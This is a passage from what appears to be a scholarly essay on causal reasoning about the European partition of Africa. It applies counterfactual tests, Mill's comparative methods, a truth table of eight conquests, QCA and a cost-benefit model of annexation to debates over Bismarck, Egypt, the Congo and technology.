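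Historians can test whether a motive was sufficient by looking for times when it was present and the decision did not follow. Bismarck had wanted to isolate France since the war of 1870–71, and Germany had held several elections in that time, but he annexed no colonies until 1884. His burst of annexations then lasted only about a year, although France remained a rival. This suggests that neither diplomacy nor elections would normally have been enough. By 1884, however, a deeper economic slump had strengthened an organised colonial movement, and Britain and France had quarrelled over Egypt, which gave him a dispute to exploit. His three motives therefore look more like joint causes than individually sufficient ones.

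That conclusion is only probable, because a motive can grow stronger. Electoral worries that were too weak to move Bismarck in 1878 might have been strong enough in 1884. Foeken himself says that political decisions seldom rest on a single consideration and that weighing the different considerations is always difficult.

### Did Egypt set off the partition?

Robinson and Gallagher's argument that the British occupation of Egypt set off the partition of Africa contains two claims. The first is that the occupation was sufficient to bring about the scramble, given the means and rivalries that already existed. The second is that it was necessary. Foeken quotes them as writing that without it there is "no reason to suppose that any international scrambles for Africa" would have begun when they did. This second claim is only about timing, so it could be true even if the partition would have come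 later anyway.

The best-known objections are to the claim that the occupation was necessary. In a 1962 article, the Belgian historian Jean Stengers traced the scramble to France's ratification of Brazza's treaty on the Congo in late 1882 and its policy of declaring protectorates on the West African coast from early 1883. Colin Newbury and A. S. Kanya-Forstner argued in 1969 that French policy in West Africa had already changed in 1879–80. But an earlier beginning would not show that the occupation was insufficient, since it could still have started the scramble if French policy had not already changed.

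The occupation was sufficient if a scramble would have followed even had Leopold, Brazza and the French officers in Senegal all stayed at home. Robinson and Gallagher argue that the occupation ended Anglo-French cooperation in Egypt and left France without compensation, which gave it a reason to compete with Britain elsewhere. Foeken accepts that this rivalry lasted throughout the partition, but he thinks the French wanted a colony on the Congo mainly to recover their old grandeur. Hopkins, in *The Victorians and Africa*, denies that the occupation precipitated the scramble in either West or East Africa. If Hopkins is right, the occupation was not sufficient either.

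The British occupation of Egypt could still have been one of several joint causes. Brazza made his treaties in 1880, and the French parliament ratified them in November 1882, about two months after the British entered Cairo. The treaties gave the deputies something to approve, and resentment over Egypt may have made them more willing to approve it. But French politics had been turning towards protectionism and colonies while Brazza was away, and naval officers and geographers were campaigning for a new policy. Parliament might therefore have ratified the treaties even without the occupation, and the dates alone don't show whether it would have.

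Simensen defends Robinson and Gallagher by pointing out that Egypt is only one part of their theory, which rests on a much broader account of how Europeans and Africans dealt with each other in the nineteenth century. Robinson and Gallagher also give much weight to the crisis in South Africa. This makes their explanation more plausible but weakens the claim about Egypt. If the occupation of Egypt needed these other conditions to have its effect, and some of them were changing, it was one element of a sufficient set, and another crisis might have taken its place.

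### The Congo and its waiting rivals

In the Congo, the backup causes were rival powers. Between 1879 and 1884, Stanley and his colleagues founded about 35 posts for Leopold and made more than 400 treaties, in which African leaders gave up their sovereign rights in return for protection. If Leopold had lost interest in early 1884, the Congo basin would probably not have stayed independent for long. France had ratified Brazza's treaties and claimed land on the north bank. Portugal claimed the mouth of the river because its sailors had discovered it in 1482, and Britain had just agreed to recognise that claim, though it dropped the agreement after German protests. In April 1884, Leopold promised France the first chance to buy his territories if he had to give them up.

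By the simple test, then, Leopold's ambition was not a cause of the Congo's loss of independence, since France or Portugal would have taken much of it without him. This is plainly the wrong answer, because his agents took it. With France as the only rival, a model of the case needs three rules:

- Leopold takes the Congo if he wants it.
- France takes the Congo if it wants it and Leopold has not taken it.
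- The Congo loses its independence if either of them takes it.

Under Halpern's 2015 definition, a historian may hold fixed the fact that France did not take the Congo. If she then removes Leopold's ambition, the Congo stays independent, so his ambition was a cause. If she removes French ambition instead, Leopold still takes the Congo whatever facts she holds fixed, so in this model French ambition was only a backup.

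Holding the French failure fixed isolates the effect of one causal path by keeping everything off that path as it was. This may seem arbitrary, since without Leopold the French would presumably have succeeded, and *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) admits that this part of the definition looks somewhat ad hoc at first. But historians do something similar when they ask who signed the treaties and built the posts.

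In the actual history, the backup cause also helped the main one. Bismarck recognised Leopold's organisation as a sovereign power in November 1884, partly because he preferred a weak state that promised free trade to a protectionist France. The French prime minister, Jules Ferry, was content with this because a state without customs duties would have little revenue and might soon have to sell to France. Other powers' fear of French ambition helped Leopold to get the Congo, so a model that included this diplomacy would probably count French ambition as a cause.

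The strength of a backup also depends on the date. In 1879 the French government would support Brazza's second expedition only through a private committee, and Brazza set out after hearing that Stanley had left for the Congo. Without Leopold, France might have moved more slowly, so removing him in 1876 might have delayed the conquest by years. By 1884 his removal would have changed little except who ruled the Congo.

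The Congo offers a better reason than grouping for giving capability some priority. Any power that replaced Leopold could have had a different motive, but it would have needed much the same steamers, rifles and medicine. Without these, neither Leopold nor his rivals could have taken the Congo, whereas removing his ambition would still have left the rivals. This argument gives capability priority only over particular motives, since no power would have taken the Congo without some motive for doing so.

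### Bunzl's doubt

In *Causal Overdetermination* (1979), the philosopher Martin Bunzl doubted that true overdetermination ever occurs. Suppose two bullets hit a man at the same moment and either would have killed him. Bunzl argued that if we describe the death closely enough, we find either preemption, in which one bullet did the fatal damage first, or joint causation, in which the two together did damage that neither would have done alone.

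Halpern shows that, under his definition, the way an outcome is described can determine whether something is a cause or only part of one. Suppose lightning and a dropped match would each have burned down a forest. If the model records only whether the forest burned, each is part of a cause. If it also records whether the fire started from lightning alone, the match alone or both, each is a cause in its own right, because without it the fire would have started differently.

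A motive can affect how a territory is colonized even if the territory would have been colonized without it. Leopold promised free trade to all nations in the Congo, while France would probably have imposed tariffs. Other powers' wish to keep the Congo open to their merchants may have made no difference to whether it lost its independence, but it did affect who ruled it and on what terms. Asking what each motive changed can reveal effects that we would miss if we asked only whether the Congo would have been colonized without it.

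But finer description cannot remove the problem altogether. If the event is the annexation exactly as it happened, then almost everything that affected it becomes necessary, including the clerk who chose the wording of a treaty. How finely the historian may describe the outcome also depends on her question. If she wants to know why nearly all of Africa fell by 1914, a French Congo counts the same as a Belgian one, and the rival powers are again backup causes. Bunzl may be right that every death by two bullets has a single correct description, but historians still have to explain broad outcomes that could have come about in several ways.

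### Dismissing a motive because another was present

Finding one sufficient motive and dismissing the rest is the opposite error to inflating a list of motives. A historian who dismisses a motive as preempted needs evidence that it did not operate in this case, as well as evidence that another motive did. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) defends a general version of this rule, which he calls the principle of presumption. Under this principle, a possible cause counts as preempted only if independent evidence shows that it was.

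Evidence for one motive is not a reason to ignore another, as Bismarck's colonial policy shows. In September 1884 his adviser Friedrich von Holstein wrote that the whole policy was simply an election stunt. But Bismarck had supported France at a conference on Egypt that June, and he worked with it to arrange the Berlin conference. These steps are hard to explain by the election alone. They are evidence that he also had a diplomatic motive, but not that this motive would have been enough by itself to produce the colonial policy.

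The same applies to Egypt, where Robinson and Gallagher emphasised the safety of the canal. Hopkins argues that later research does not support their view that Britain intervened reluctantly to protect it. He points to large and growing British interests in the country, which both Conservative and Liberal governments upheld after Egypt's bankruptcy in 1876. Ministers could have had both motives, so evidence of one does not rule out the other. To rule out either, a historian needs evidence of how the cabinet reached its decision, such as a proposal to intervene that ministers rejected when only the canal or only British investments were at stake. A dispatch that mentions only the canal is weaker evidence, because a minister might well prefer to write about defending a sea route rather than protecting bondholders.

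## Comparing cases: Mill's methods with few conquests

Counterfactual tests rely on a historian's judgement of what would have happened in Africa without quinine, or what a cabinet would have done without one of its motives. Historians can check that judgement against some real wars, because invaders have sometimes lost with better weapons and won without them. Such comparisons are difficult because historians know only a modest number of attempted conquests well, and these differ in dozens of ways.

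### Three methods of comparison

The usual rules for such comparisons come from the philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic* (1843).

A historian using the method of agreement collects cases of conquest and looks for conditions they share. If one conquest happened without a given condition, that condition was not necessary for conquest in general. If all the cases have only one condition in common, Mill's rule is to infer that this condition is causally connected to conquest.

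A historian using the method of difference compares a conquest with a failure. Whatever was present in the failure was not sufficient for conquest. If the two cases differ in only one condition, that condition was necessary in the circumstances and completed a set of conditions sufficient for conquest. Headrick's 2010 book compares the Spaniards in the Americas with the Portuguese in Africa in much this way. Both had sixteenth-century ships, steel and guns, so these cannot explain why only the Spaniards won a large land empire. In *Imperialism and Technology*, Headrick calls the African disease environment the better explanation.

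The method of concomitant variation is for conditions that come in degrees. If conquest increases when the lead in weapons increases, the two are probably connected, although this doesn't show that the lead is necessary or sufficient for conquest. Headrick observes that the West's periods of technological creativity coincide with its periods of expansion. But he also thinks that competition among Western states drove both, in which case they would rise together even if neither affected the other. The pattern also does not hold after 1945, when insurgents defeated France, the Soviet Union and the United States on the ground even though all three controlled the air.

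### Mill's own objection

Mill thought that none of these methods could settle a social question. His example was whether tariffs make a country rich. The method of difference would require two nations alike in everything except their tariffs. Mill considered this impossible even in principle, because a nation's tariffs result from its situation, interests and opinions, so two nations alike in all of those would have the same tariffs.

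The Spanish and Portuguese cases are not closely matched either. Smallpox killed a large part of the population of Mexico during the conquest, and many of the Aztec empire's subjects and neighbours wanted to see it fall. The Portuguese in Africa had no such help from smallpox, and they faced people who already worked iron. Seawright points out that a randomized experiment does not depend on its individual cases being interchangeable. Random assignment and large numbers make its groups alike on average. A comparison of two empires has neither, so it cannot tolerate differences like these in the same way.

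Mill also considered comparing one nation that has tariffs and prospers with two free-trading nations that do not prosper, each of which has a different half of the first nation's other advantages. This comparison does not rule out those advantages as the cause of the prosperity, because the rich nation may have needed both halves. Similarly, suppose an invader with rifles, allies and a good harbour wins, while one with only allies and another with only a harbour lose. Allies and a harbour together might have been enough without the rifles, so the comparison does not show that the rifles were decisive.

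He was even less impressed by the method of agreement. If an effect can have several causes, a case without one of them shows only that the effect can happen without that cause, not that the cause contributes nothing when it is present. So even if the British conquered India without better weapons, rifles may still have made a difference in Africa.

Mill preferred to work out what a cause would tend to produce from what is known of human motives, and then check this against history. Kurzman (2025), in *The strange career of Millian methods in comparative social science*, compares this approach with astronomy and says that many people wrongly believe Mill endorsed the methods of agreement and difference for social research. According to Kurzman, few social scientists had heard of Mill's methods in 1970, but these two had become standard within a decade.

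The objection is strong against anyone who hopes to discover the cause of conquest by comparing a few cases, but much weaker against using a case to refute a general claim. A single conquest by a side without better weapons refutes the claim that conquest always requires them, however unusual that conquest was in other ways.

### Eight cases

A truth table lists cases and records whether each condition was present. The table below has four conditions, each of which can in principle be judged without knowing who won.

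- Lead: the invaders' weapons and transport were clearly better than the defenders' at the start of the period.
- Motive: a government, company or commander wanted control badly enough to fight for it.
- Allies: a state or large faction in the territory fought on the European side.
- Disease barrier: disease was likely to kill at least a quarter of newly arrived Europeans within a year, given the medicine they had.

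"Conquest" means that Europeans controlled most of the territory, or most of its population, by the end of the period.

| Case | Lead | Motive | Allies | Disease barrier | Conquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1519–21 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Portuguese in tropical Africa, 1570–1600 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| British India, 1757–1818 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tropical Africa, 1800–50 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
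| Algeria, 1830–47 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Afghanistan, 1839–42 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tropical Africa except Ethiopia, 1880–1914 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ethiopia, 1895–96 | No | Yes | No | No | No |

The reasons for the codings are these:

- Mexico: Cortés had steel, horses and guns, wanted gold and land, and had thousands of Tlaxcalan allies. Disease struck the Spaniards too, a fact that the review in Connections says Headrick overlooks, but it was far worse for the defenders.
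- Portuguese in Africa: the crown sent armies to look for gold on the Zambezi and silver in Angola. They had more guns than their opponents and some African allies, but fever destroyed much of the force.
- India: many Indian armies had comparable muskets and cannon. The East India Company wanted revenue and had Indian allies and soldiers, and its European troops died at much lower rates than those in West Africa.
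- Tropical Africa before 1850: both sides had muskets, and Britain was trying to withdraw its people from Sierra Leone. The Fante fought beside the British against the Asante.
- Algeria: both sides used muzzle-loading guns, though the French had more artillery. France wanted the country, some tribes fought for it, and deaths from disease were well below the threshold.
- Afghanistan: Afghan long guns outranged British muskets. Britain wanted a ruler who would keep Russia out, but the man it chose, Shah Shuja, had little support.
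- Tropical Africa after 1880: Europeans had breech-loaders, rival claims to pursue and allies such as Buganda, and quinine had helped to reduce deaths.
- Ethiopia: Emperor Menelik had around 100,000 men, most of them with rifles, and nearly all the great lords fought for him. Italy wanted a protectorate.

Several of these judgements follow Headrick, who finds technology an inadequate explanation in both India and Portuguese Africa. He treats the British defeat in Afghanistan and the very costly French conquest of Algeria as signs that Europe's older advantages in weapons, tactics and organisation had reached their limits by the early nineteenth century.

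### What the cases refute

| Claim | Cases that refute it |
|---|---|
| A lead is necessary | India, Algeria |
| A lead is sufficient | Portuguese in Africa |
| A lead and a motive are jointly sufficient | Portuguese in Africa |
| A motive is necessary | None |
| A motive is sufficient | Portuguese in Africa, Afghanistan, Ethiopia |
| Allies are necessary | None |
| Allies are sufficient | Portuguese in Africa, tropical Africa before 1850 |
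| Freedom from a disease barrier is necessary | None |
| A lead, a motive and no disease barrier are jointly sufficient | None |
| A motive, allies and no disease barrier are jointly sufficient | None |

Refuting a claim with these cases is more informative than finding that it survives them, because a claim can survive by chance. If a condition has nothing to do with conquest but is present in three-quarters of all wars, it has about a 32 percent chance (0.75⁴) of appearing in all four successful conquests. The claim that motive is necessary is even easier to satisfy, because seven of the eight cases contain wars that somebody started to gain control.

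Broad rows can also hide counterexamples. The row for tropical Africa after 1880 includes Madagascar, which France conquered in 1895 even though disease killed more than a third of the French soldiers. A separate row for Madagascar would refute the claim that conquest requires the absence of a disease barrier.

The four conquests have a motive, allies and no disease barrier, and none of the failures has all three. Two of the conquests have a technological lead and two do not. So a rule that fits the table perfectly is:

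conquest if and only if motive and allies and no disease barrier

The comparison has eliminated a lead in weapons, but this doesn't show that capability is unimportant. Whether there was a disease barrier depended partly on medicine, which is one of the means of conquest, and the ability to recruit and pay allies is part of organisation. Allies may also have joined the Europeans because they expected the side with better guns to win. The table therefore provides little evidence about capability in the wider sense, which would have to include most of the other columns.

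Yes-or-no coding can also hide differences of degree. The Portuguese in the 1570s and the Europeans of the 1880s have the same entries except for disease, so by the method of difference the disease barrier explains why their outcomes differed. But breech-loaders gave a much greater advantage over muskets than the slow matchlocks of the 1570s had given over spears and bows. A historian who replaced "lead" with a measure of how fast each side could fire would find two differences between these cases and could not tell which one mattered.

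### Recoding Ethiopia

The most disputable entry in the table is Ethiopia's "no" for a technological lead. According to the Connections review, Headrick argues that over-confident aggressors can forfeit their technological superiority, as in Ethiopia, which implies that Italy had such superiority. Italy was also industrialising and made its own artillery, while Ethiopia had to buy nearly all its modern weapons abroad.

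If the entry changes to "yes", Ethiopia becomes a case in which an invader had a lead, a motive and no disease barrier, and still lost. The claim that these three conditions are jointly sufficient for conquest, which was consistent with the original entry, would then be false. It is probably the most important claim in the table for anyone who thinks technology decided the partition, and it depends on this one entry.

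The change also affects a comparison of probabilities. Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity*, criticises Mill's methods for considering only deterministic relationships and recommends comparing conditional probabilities, here how often conquest succeeded with a technological lead and without one. In the original table, invaders with a lead succeeded in two cases out of three, and those without one in two out of five. After the recoding, both groups succeeded in two out of four, so the apparent advantage of better technology disappears. The samples are too small to show whether a lead helped.

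The right coding depends on what "lead" measures. Under the rule stated above, which compares the weapons the two armies actually had, "no" is the better answer. Someone who prefers to measure national industry can defend "yes", but then has to apply that measure to every row. Britain in 1839 was far more industrial than Afghanistan, so Afghanistan would also change to "yes" and become another case of defeat despite a lead.

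India is open to dispute for a different reason. Headrick credits the Company's tactics and organisation. A historian who counted the Company's Indian soldiers as part of that organisation, and considered the help of Indian princes minor, would enter "no" under allies. India would then match Afghanistan in all four conditions but have the opposite outcome, and the rule above would fail. The Connections review supports keeping the "yes", because it argues that Headrick underestimates what local people contributed to European empires in India and most of the Americas.

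### Lieberson's critique

In *Small N's and big conclusions* (1991), the sociologist Stanley Lieberson made the best-known argument against applying Mill's methods of agreement and difference to a few cases. He says researchers who do this have to assume that causes are deterministic, measurements contain no errors, the outcome has only one cause and causes do not interact. He considers these assumptions normally inappropriate for social processes.

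Suppose a technological lead raises the chance of conquest from 40 to 80 percent, and a historian studies four wars in which the invader had a lead and four in which it did not. The chance that at least one invader with a lead loses is about 59 percent, and the chance that at least one without a lead wins is about 87 percent. She will therefore probably find, correctly, that a lead is neither necessary nor sufficient for conquest. But if she concludes that technology made no difference, she will have missed a cause that doubles the chance of success.

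Measurement errors accumulate quickly. The table of eight cases has 40 entries. If each independently had a 95 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all were correct would be about 13 percent.

Interaction is a problem because a cause may have its effect only in combination with others. A comparison of two armies with heavy losses from disease could make fast-firing rifles look useless, because soldiers who die of fever on the way to a battle can't use them there. Mill had already warned that his account of the methods assumed, for simplicity, that each effect had one cause.

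### Replies to Lieberson

Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), introduced in Charles Ragin's *The Comparative Method* (1987), answers the objections about single causes and interaction. The researcher looks for combinations of conditions instead of testing each condition by itself, and she expects several combinations to lead to the same outcome, as in Mackie's formula for the house fire. When two combinations differ in only one condition and have the same outcome, she drops that condition. Mexico and India have the same entries except that only Mexico has a lead, and both end in conquest, so the lead is superfluous in that combination. This step produced the rule about motive, allies and disease.

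Later versions of QCA partly answer the complaint about determinism by allowing a condition to be partly present and tolerating some exceptions. One common measure is consistency, the share of cases with a given combination of conditions that also have the outcome. With Ethiopia recoded, the combination of a lead, a motive and no disease barrier has a consistency of two out of three. Researchers often require 75 or 80 percent, and by that standard they would reject the combination.

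QCA cannot make up for missing cases. Four conditions can combine in 16 ways, and the eight cases cover only five of them. For example, none of the eight has an invader with a lead and a motive but no allies and no disease barrier, unless Ethiopia is recoded. To simplify further, the researcher has to guess what would have happened in the combinations that have no cases, which again means relying on counterfactuals.

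Another reply is that Lieberson judges the method by standards meant for a different kind of claim. Mahoney and Terrie (2007), in *Comparative-Historical Analysis in Contemporary Political Science*, distinguish statistical research, which estimates a cause's average effect over a large population, from comparative-historical research, which tries to explain particular outcomes. Claims about necessity and sufficiency often suit the second kind. Gary Goertz and Jack Levy add that a claim of necessity about one case is a counterfactual, so a historian can examine it within that case, for example by asking whether Leopold could have held the Congo without river steamers, and does not need a sample.

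This reply makes accuracy more important, as Mahoney and Terrie recognise. A statistician can tolerate some random error in a large sample, but changing the value of one or a few variables can overturn a comparative-historical theory. Mahoney and Terrie therefore think researchers should try to eliminate measurement error in every case they study. They also defend limiting a theory to a small set of similar cases, because a theory that leaves out an important variable may fail when applied more widely. That is reasonable if the historian fixes the limits in advance, but not if she excludes India after finding that it contradicts her theory.

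Process tracing makes up for the small number of cases by using more evidence from inside each one. The researcher works out what steps should have occurred if the cause operated, and looks for traces of them. Mahoney and Terrie found process tracing in more than half of the 107 articles they examined from three comparative politics journals. If disease defeated the Portuguese on the Zambezi, for example, the records should show soldiers falling ill before the army broke up, and commanders turning back for lack of healthy men. But even if fever destroyed the Portuguese force, that wouldn't show that disease was necessary for the defeat, because a healthy force of the same size might also have lost to its African opponents.

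None of these replies justifies the strongest conclusions that people draw from a few conquests. A cause need not work the same way in every war. Humphreys and Suganami criticise some research on why democracies avoid war with one another for assuming that a single mechanism must operate in every case. Steamers may have won one war by carrying supplies, shortened another by bringing reinforcements and had no effect on a third.

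### Choosing and coding the cases

A common error is to study only successful conquests. A writer who looks only at Mexico and at Africa after 1880 will find that the conquerors had better weapons every time, and may conclude that better weapons bring conquest. This selection leaves out every case that could refute the conclusion, such as the Portuguese failure in Africa.

Successful conquests are the right cases for testing necessity, but a writer who looks only at tropical Africa after 1880 will miss counterexamples such as India. Mahoney and Terrie defend choosing cases by their outcome more generally, arguing that it biases estimates of average effects but causes no such bias when the researcher covers every case within the scope of her theory. Their defence does not cover someone who uses a handful of victories to show what technology generally achieves.

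Failures are also harder to find than successes. A defeated expedition leaves some records, but a government that decides against sending one may leave only a memorandum. The eight cases above include just one in which Europeans mostly stayed away, so they are a poor guide to how often high costs kept governments from attempting conquest.

The other common error is to code capability from the outcome. A historian who knows that Italy lost at Adwa may decide that it can't have had much of an advantage, and one who knows that Britain won in India may decide that its organisation must have been superior. Capability then predicts victory perfectly, because the historian has inferred it from victory. Historians can easily make the same mistake with motives, calling French determination in Algeria strong because the French stayed and British determination in Afghanistan weak because the British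 left.

Historians can guard against hindsight by writing down the coding rule first and applying it to evidence from before the war. "Organisation" needs particular care because it is hard to measure. A historian could use how regularly each army paid its soldiers, or how long it could keep them in the field. Ideally, the coder wouldn't know the outcomes, but almost anyone who knows enough about Adwa to judge the two armies also knows who won.

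### Who was colonised, and when

Statistical studies avoid some of these problems by using many more cases. In *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization*, Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein (2012) try to explain which countries Europeans colonised and when, and say they know of no earlier statistical attempt to do so for a large set of countries. Their sample of 111 countries holds about 95 percent of the world's population outside Europe. Western European powers colonised 92 of these countries between 1463 and 1937 and did not colonise the other 19.

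They measured each country's development before European expansion by how long organised states had existed there, how long ago its people took up farming, and its technology in 1500, including writing, ploughs, steel and firearms. They also measured its distance from Europe by sea and by land, its latitude and how well its environment suited malaria. One set of regressions estimated whether a country would be colonised, and another estimated the date of colonisation for the 92 that were.

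Countries that were more developed by 1500 were less likely to become colonies, and those that did were colonised later. The same was true of countries farther from Europe and from the equator. The full model of whether colonisation occurred had a pseudo-R² of 0.564, which Ertan and colleagues interpret as explaining over half of the variation. With the three measures of development alone, the pseudo-R² was 0.247. All the factors together explained just under half of the variation in colonisation dates.

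A given distance over land reduced the chance of colonisation roughly eleven to sixteen times as much as the same distance by sea. Ertan and colleagues point out that this ratio resembles some estimates of the relative cost of land and sea transport before railways. It fits the idea that governments colonised places that were cheap to reach, though distance also affects trade and how much Europeans knew about a place.

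Malaria had no statistically significant effect on whether Europeans colonised a country, but countries with more of it became colonies significantly later. This is consistent with the view that disease delayed the conquest of Africa. The study cannot show whether Europeans could have conquered the interior without quinine to treat malaria, because its data run to 1937. By then, Europeans had used quinine for about a century and had colonised every African country in the sample except Liberia.

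A single disputed case matters much less here than in a table of eight. Ertan and colleagues count Ethiopia as colonised because Italy occupied it from 1936. When they dropped it or counted it as never colonised, the overall results stayed largely the same. In some of these versions, none of the three measures of development was significant alone, but they remained jointly significant. The published version, *Who was colonized and when?* (Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman, 2016), reaches the same main conclusion about early development. According to its abstract, the effects of distance, disease and latitude are less robust to the choice of countries.

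The results support capability in a relative sense, since a society with a long history of states, farming and metalworking was presumably better able to resist. They are weaker for Africa and Asia, the regions that matter most here. Among the 62 colonised countries there, the three measures of development alone explained only 6.8 percent of the variation in dates, compared with a little under a quarter in the whole sample. The regressions also contain no direct measure of what Europeans wanted or of improvements in their weapons and medicine. They can help explain why Europeans colonised Mexico centuries before Morocco, but they cannot show whether the rifle, the steamer or a change of motive set off the scramble around 1880.

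## Modelling how cheaper conquest turns existing motives into annexations

For much of the nineteenth century, merchants and missionaries asked European governments to take control of parts of Africa, and the governments usually refused. They may have changed their minds because conquest became cheaper, which made existing motives worth acting on. A truth table cannot show this, because it leaves out the strength of a motive and the cost of acting on it.

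### Headrick's model of causality

In *The Tools of Empire*, Headrick (1981) argued that European powers expanded so quickly because technology reduced the money and lives that conquest required. In a section of the introduction headed "A new model of causality", Headrick proposes that new means can awaken or strengthen a motive, and that a motive can prompt people to search for means.

His later remark that a technological advantage is itself a motive fits the same model. In *Imperialism and Technology* he explains this motive as a kind of temptation. States that can coerce a weaker society often do, although no technology forces anyone to use it and the nuclear powers have avoided using their atomic weapons since 1945. He also cites the historian Michael Adas, who argued that Europeans took their better machines as proof that they were a superior people. People who believe this may come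 to think they have a right, or even a duty, to rule.

In the model, technology can therefore affect conquest in two ways. By making conquest cheaper, it may let a government act on a motive it already had, or it may create the motive. Historians can sometimes tell these apart from government records. If a minister rejected a plan in 1855 because it was too expensive and his successor approved it in 1880, the motive came first. If nobody in the government had shown any interest in a territory until the army could take it, the new capability probably helped to create the motive.

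### A rule for deciding whether to annex

The claim about cost is easier to examine as a decision rule. A government annexes a territory if

pV − c − (1 − p)L > 0

Here V is how much more the government values holding the territory than leaving it alone, p is the chance that the conquest succeeds, and c is the cost, which the government incurs whether it wins or loses. L is the further loss if the conquest fails, such as Italy's humiliation at Adwa. All four are the government's expectations, so the rule can describe a decision that turned out to be foolish.

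Rearranging the rule gives the lowest value at which conquest is worth attempting:

V > (c + (1 − p)L) / p

The right-hand side is a threshold. Quinine and steamers lowered it mainly by reducing c. Machine guns raised p, and reduced c where they allowed a smaller force to do the same work. Trade, strategy, prestige and the other motives are part of V.

### Twelve territories

Suppose there are twelve territories, worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12. The loss from failure is 2 throughout. With the old technology, a conquest has a 0.5 chance of success and costs 4. With the new technology, it has a 0.9 chance and costs 1.

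| Situation | Threshold | Territories annexed |
|---|---|---|
| Old technology | 10 | 2 |
| Only the chance of success improves | 4.67 | 8 |
| Only the cost falls | 4 | 8 |
| New technology | 1.33 | 11 |
| Old technology, every value doubled | 10 | 7 |
| New technology, every territory worth 1 | 1.33 | 0 |

The territory worth 8, for example, is worth the same to the government under both technologies, but the expected return from conquering it rises from −1 under the old (0.5 × 8 − 4 − 1) to 6 under the new (0.9 × 8 − 1 − 0.2).

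New technology raises the number of annexations from two to eleven without any change in motive. A historian who searched the archives for a new motive behind the nine additional annexations would not find one. She might then conclude that whichever old motive appeared most often in the files had grown stronger.

But an increase in annexations doesn't prove that conquest became cheaper. Doubling every value under the old technology raises the number of annexations from two to seven. To tell whether costs fell or values rose, a historian needs direct evidence of both. If both changed, she must also decide how much of the increase to attribute to each.

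In the last row, better technology has no effect, because a territory worth 1 still has an expected return of −0.3. The effect of cheaper conquest depends on how many territories have values between the new threshold and the old one. The government would have taken those above the old threshold anyway, and it still leaves those below the new one alone. Better technology could therefore have had a large effect in a continent with many moderately valuable territories, but very little in one where each territory was either very valuable or nearly worthless.

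How much the territories differ in value also affects how sudden the change is. Suppose all twelve are worth 5 and the threshold falls slowly from 10. The government annexes nothing for years, then wants to annex all twelve at once when the threshold drops below 5. The last small improvement looks like the trigger, though it may have been no larger than the earlier ones. This could explain why the scramble was sudden even though medicine and weapons had improved slowly over the previous forty years. The explanation requires many territories to have had similar values, and nobody can measure those values well enough to check.

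### What happens if a rival may take it

Leaving a territory alone is less attractive if a rival will then take it. Suppose again that every territory is worth 1 to Britain, so Britain annexes none of them even with the new technology. Now suppose that France may take any territory Britain leaves, and that French tariffs would then cost British merchants 1. If British ministers think there is an even chance that France will take each territory, V rises to 1.5, which is above the threshold of 1.33, and they annex all twelve.

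France can reason in the same way. If it places the same values on the territories, each government will move inland if it thinks the chance of the other moving is greater than one in three. With the same technology and trade, both powers may therefore stay on the coast because neither expects the other to move, or both may hurry inland because each expects the other to.

Cheaper conquest also makes it more reasonable to fear that a rival will annex a territory first. In 1830, Britain had little reason to worry about a French annexation of the upper Niger, because France could hardly have afforded one, but by 1885 France could. New technology therefore lowered how valuable a territory had to be for a power to annex it, and also made each power value claiming territory before its rivals more highly. This may partly explain why European powers claimed places that few of them would have wanted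 for their own sake, such as much of the Sahara.

### Formal models of empire

Economists and political scientists have built more elaborate models from the same parts. One is meant to explain the end of colonial empires as well as their growth. In this theory, technological shocks allow powerful states to expand, but rising wages make soldiers more expensive (c rises again in the decision rule), the conquered gradually acquire better weapons (p falls), and economic development reduces the gains from seizing land, minerals and capital (V falls).

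The fall in V separates the ability to conquer from the willingness to do so. If the twelve territories keep the new technology's threshold but lose nine-tenths of their value, the best of them is worth 1.2, so the government annexes none. Similarly, since the mid-twentieth century, states that could conquer weak neighbours have mostly not tried to colonise them, which is further evidence that capability is not sufficient for conquest.

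In another model, rulers first build empires for tribute and resources, and the political class then comes to see ruling an empire as part of its identity. Giving up a colony would hurt the class's self-image, so it may keep the colony after the profits have gone. Past conquests then contribute to V, along with trade and strategy.

These models show that an explanation based on costs and benefits is coherent and can cover several centuries, but they cannot establish that the cost of conquering Africa fell between 1830 and 1880, or that it fell by enough to matter.

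### Did conquest become cheaper?

There is better evidence on deaths than on money. As European death rates in West Africa fell, holding a conquered territory took fewer European lives, though soldiers on campaign benefited much less.

In *The River War*, Winston Churchill, who took part in the reconquest of the Sudan in 1896–98, put its cost at about £2.4 million, half of it for railways. That is about a quarter of the nearly £9 million Britain spent in 1868 on rescuing hostages from Ethiopia. The comparison is a little unfair, because the later army started from neighbouring Egypt and consisted mostly of low-paid Egyptian and Sudanese troops.

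Some forces were far smaller. In early 1903, fewer than 800 soldiers, nearly all of them African, took the walled city of Kano in the Sokoto Caliphate with a few Maxims and light field guns. *Imperialism and War Technology* argues that rapid-firing weapons let relatively tiny European forces defeat huge armies, and that those armies usually attacked, which made them easier to defeat.

Conquest remained expensive against opponents with modern rifles. When Britain went to war with the two Boer republics in South Africa in 1899, Parliament first voted £10 million for it. By 1902 the war had cost more than £200 million and involved about 450,000 troops from across the empire. The £10 million is the better figure for explaining why the cabinet went to war, because ministers did not know they would need twenty times as much. Expected spending is therefore a better basis for estimating c than actual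 spending, and it may have fallen further than actual costs after a run of easy victories.

The figures suggest that conquest became much cheaper where Africans lacked modern weapons. But there are too few figures, and the campaigns they come from differ too much, to show how much of the fall was due to technology.

### The West African commodity boom

The evidence that benefits rose is more systematic. *An Economic Rationale for the West African Scramble* (Frankema, Williamson and Woltjer, 2018) collected the prices and quantities of more than 50 products that African ports exported between 1808 and 1939. West Africa mainly exported groundnuts, palm oil that Europeans used for soap and machine grease, and gum for the textile and food industries.

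The main measure is the net barter terms of trade, the price of a region's exports divided by the price of its imports. When it rises, a sack of groundnuts buys more cloth. For British trade with West Africa, the measure rose by about three-quarters between the early 1830s and the early 1850s. For West Africa as a whole, it kept rising until the mid-1880s, while in South Asia it peaked in 1861.

Frankema and colleagues then separated the effect of prices from the effect of quantities on what West African exports could buy:

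| 1853–85, growth per year | British West Africa | French West Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Export prices | 0.83% | 1.67% |
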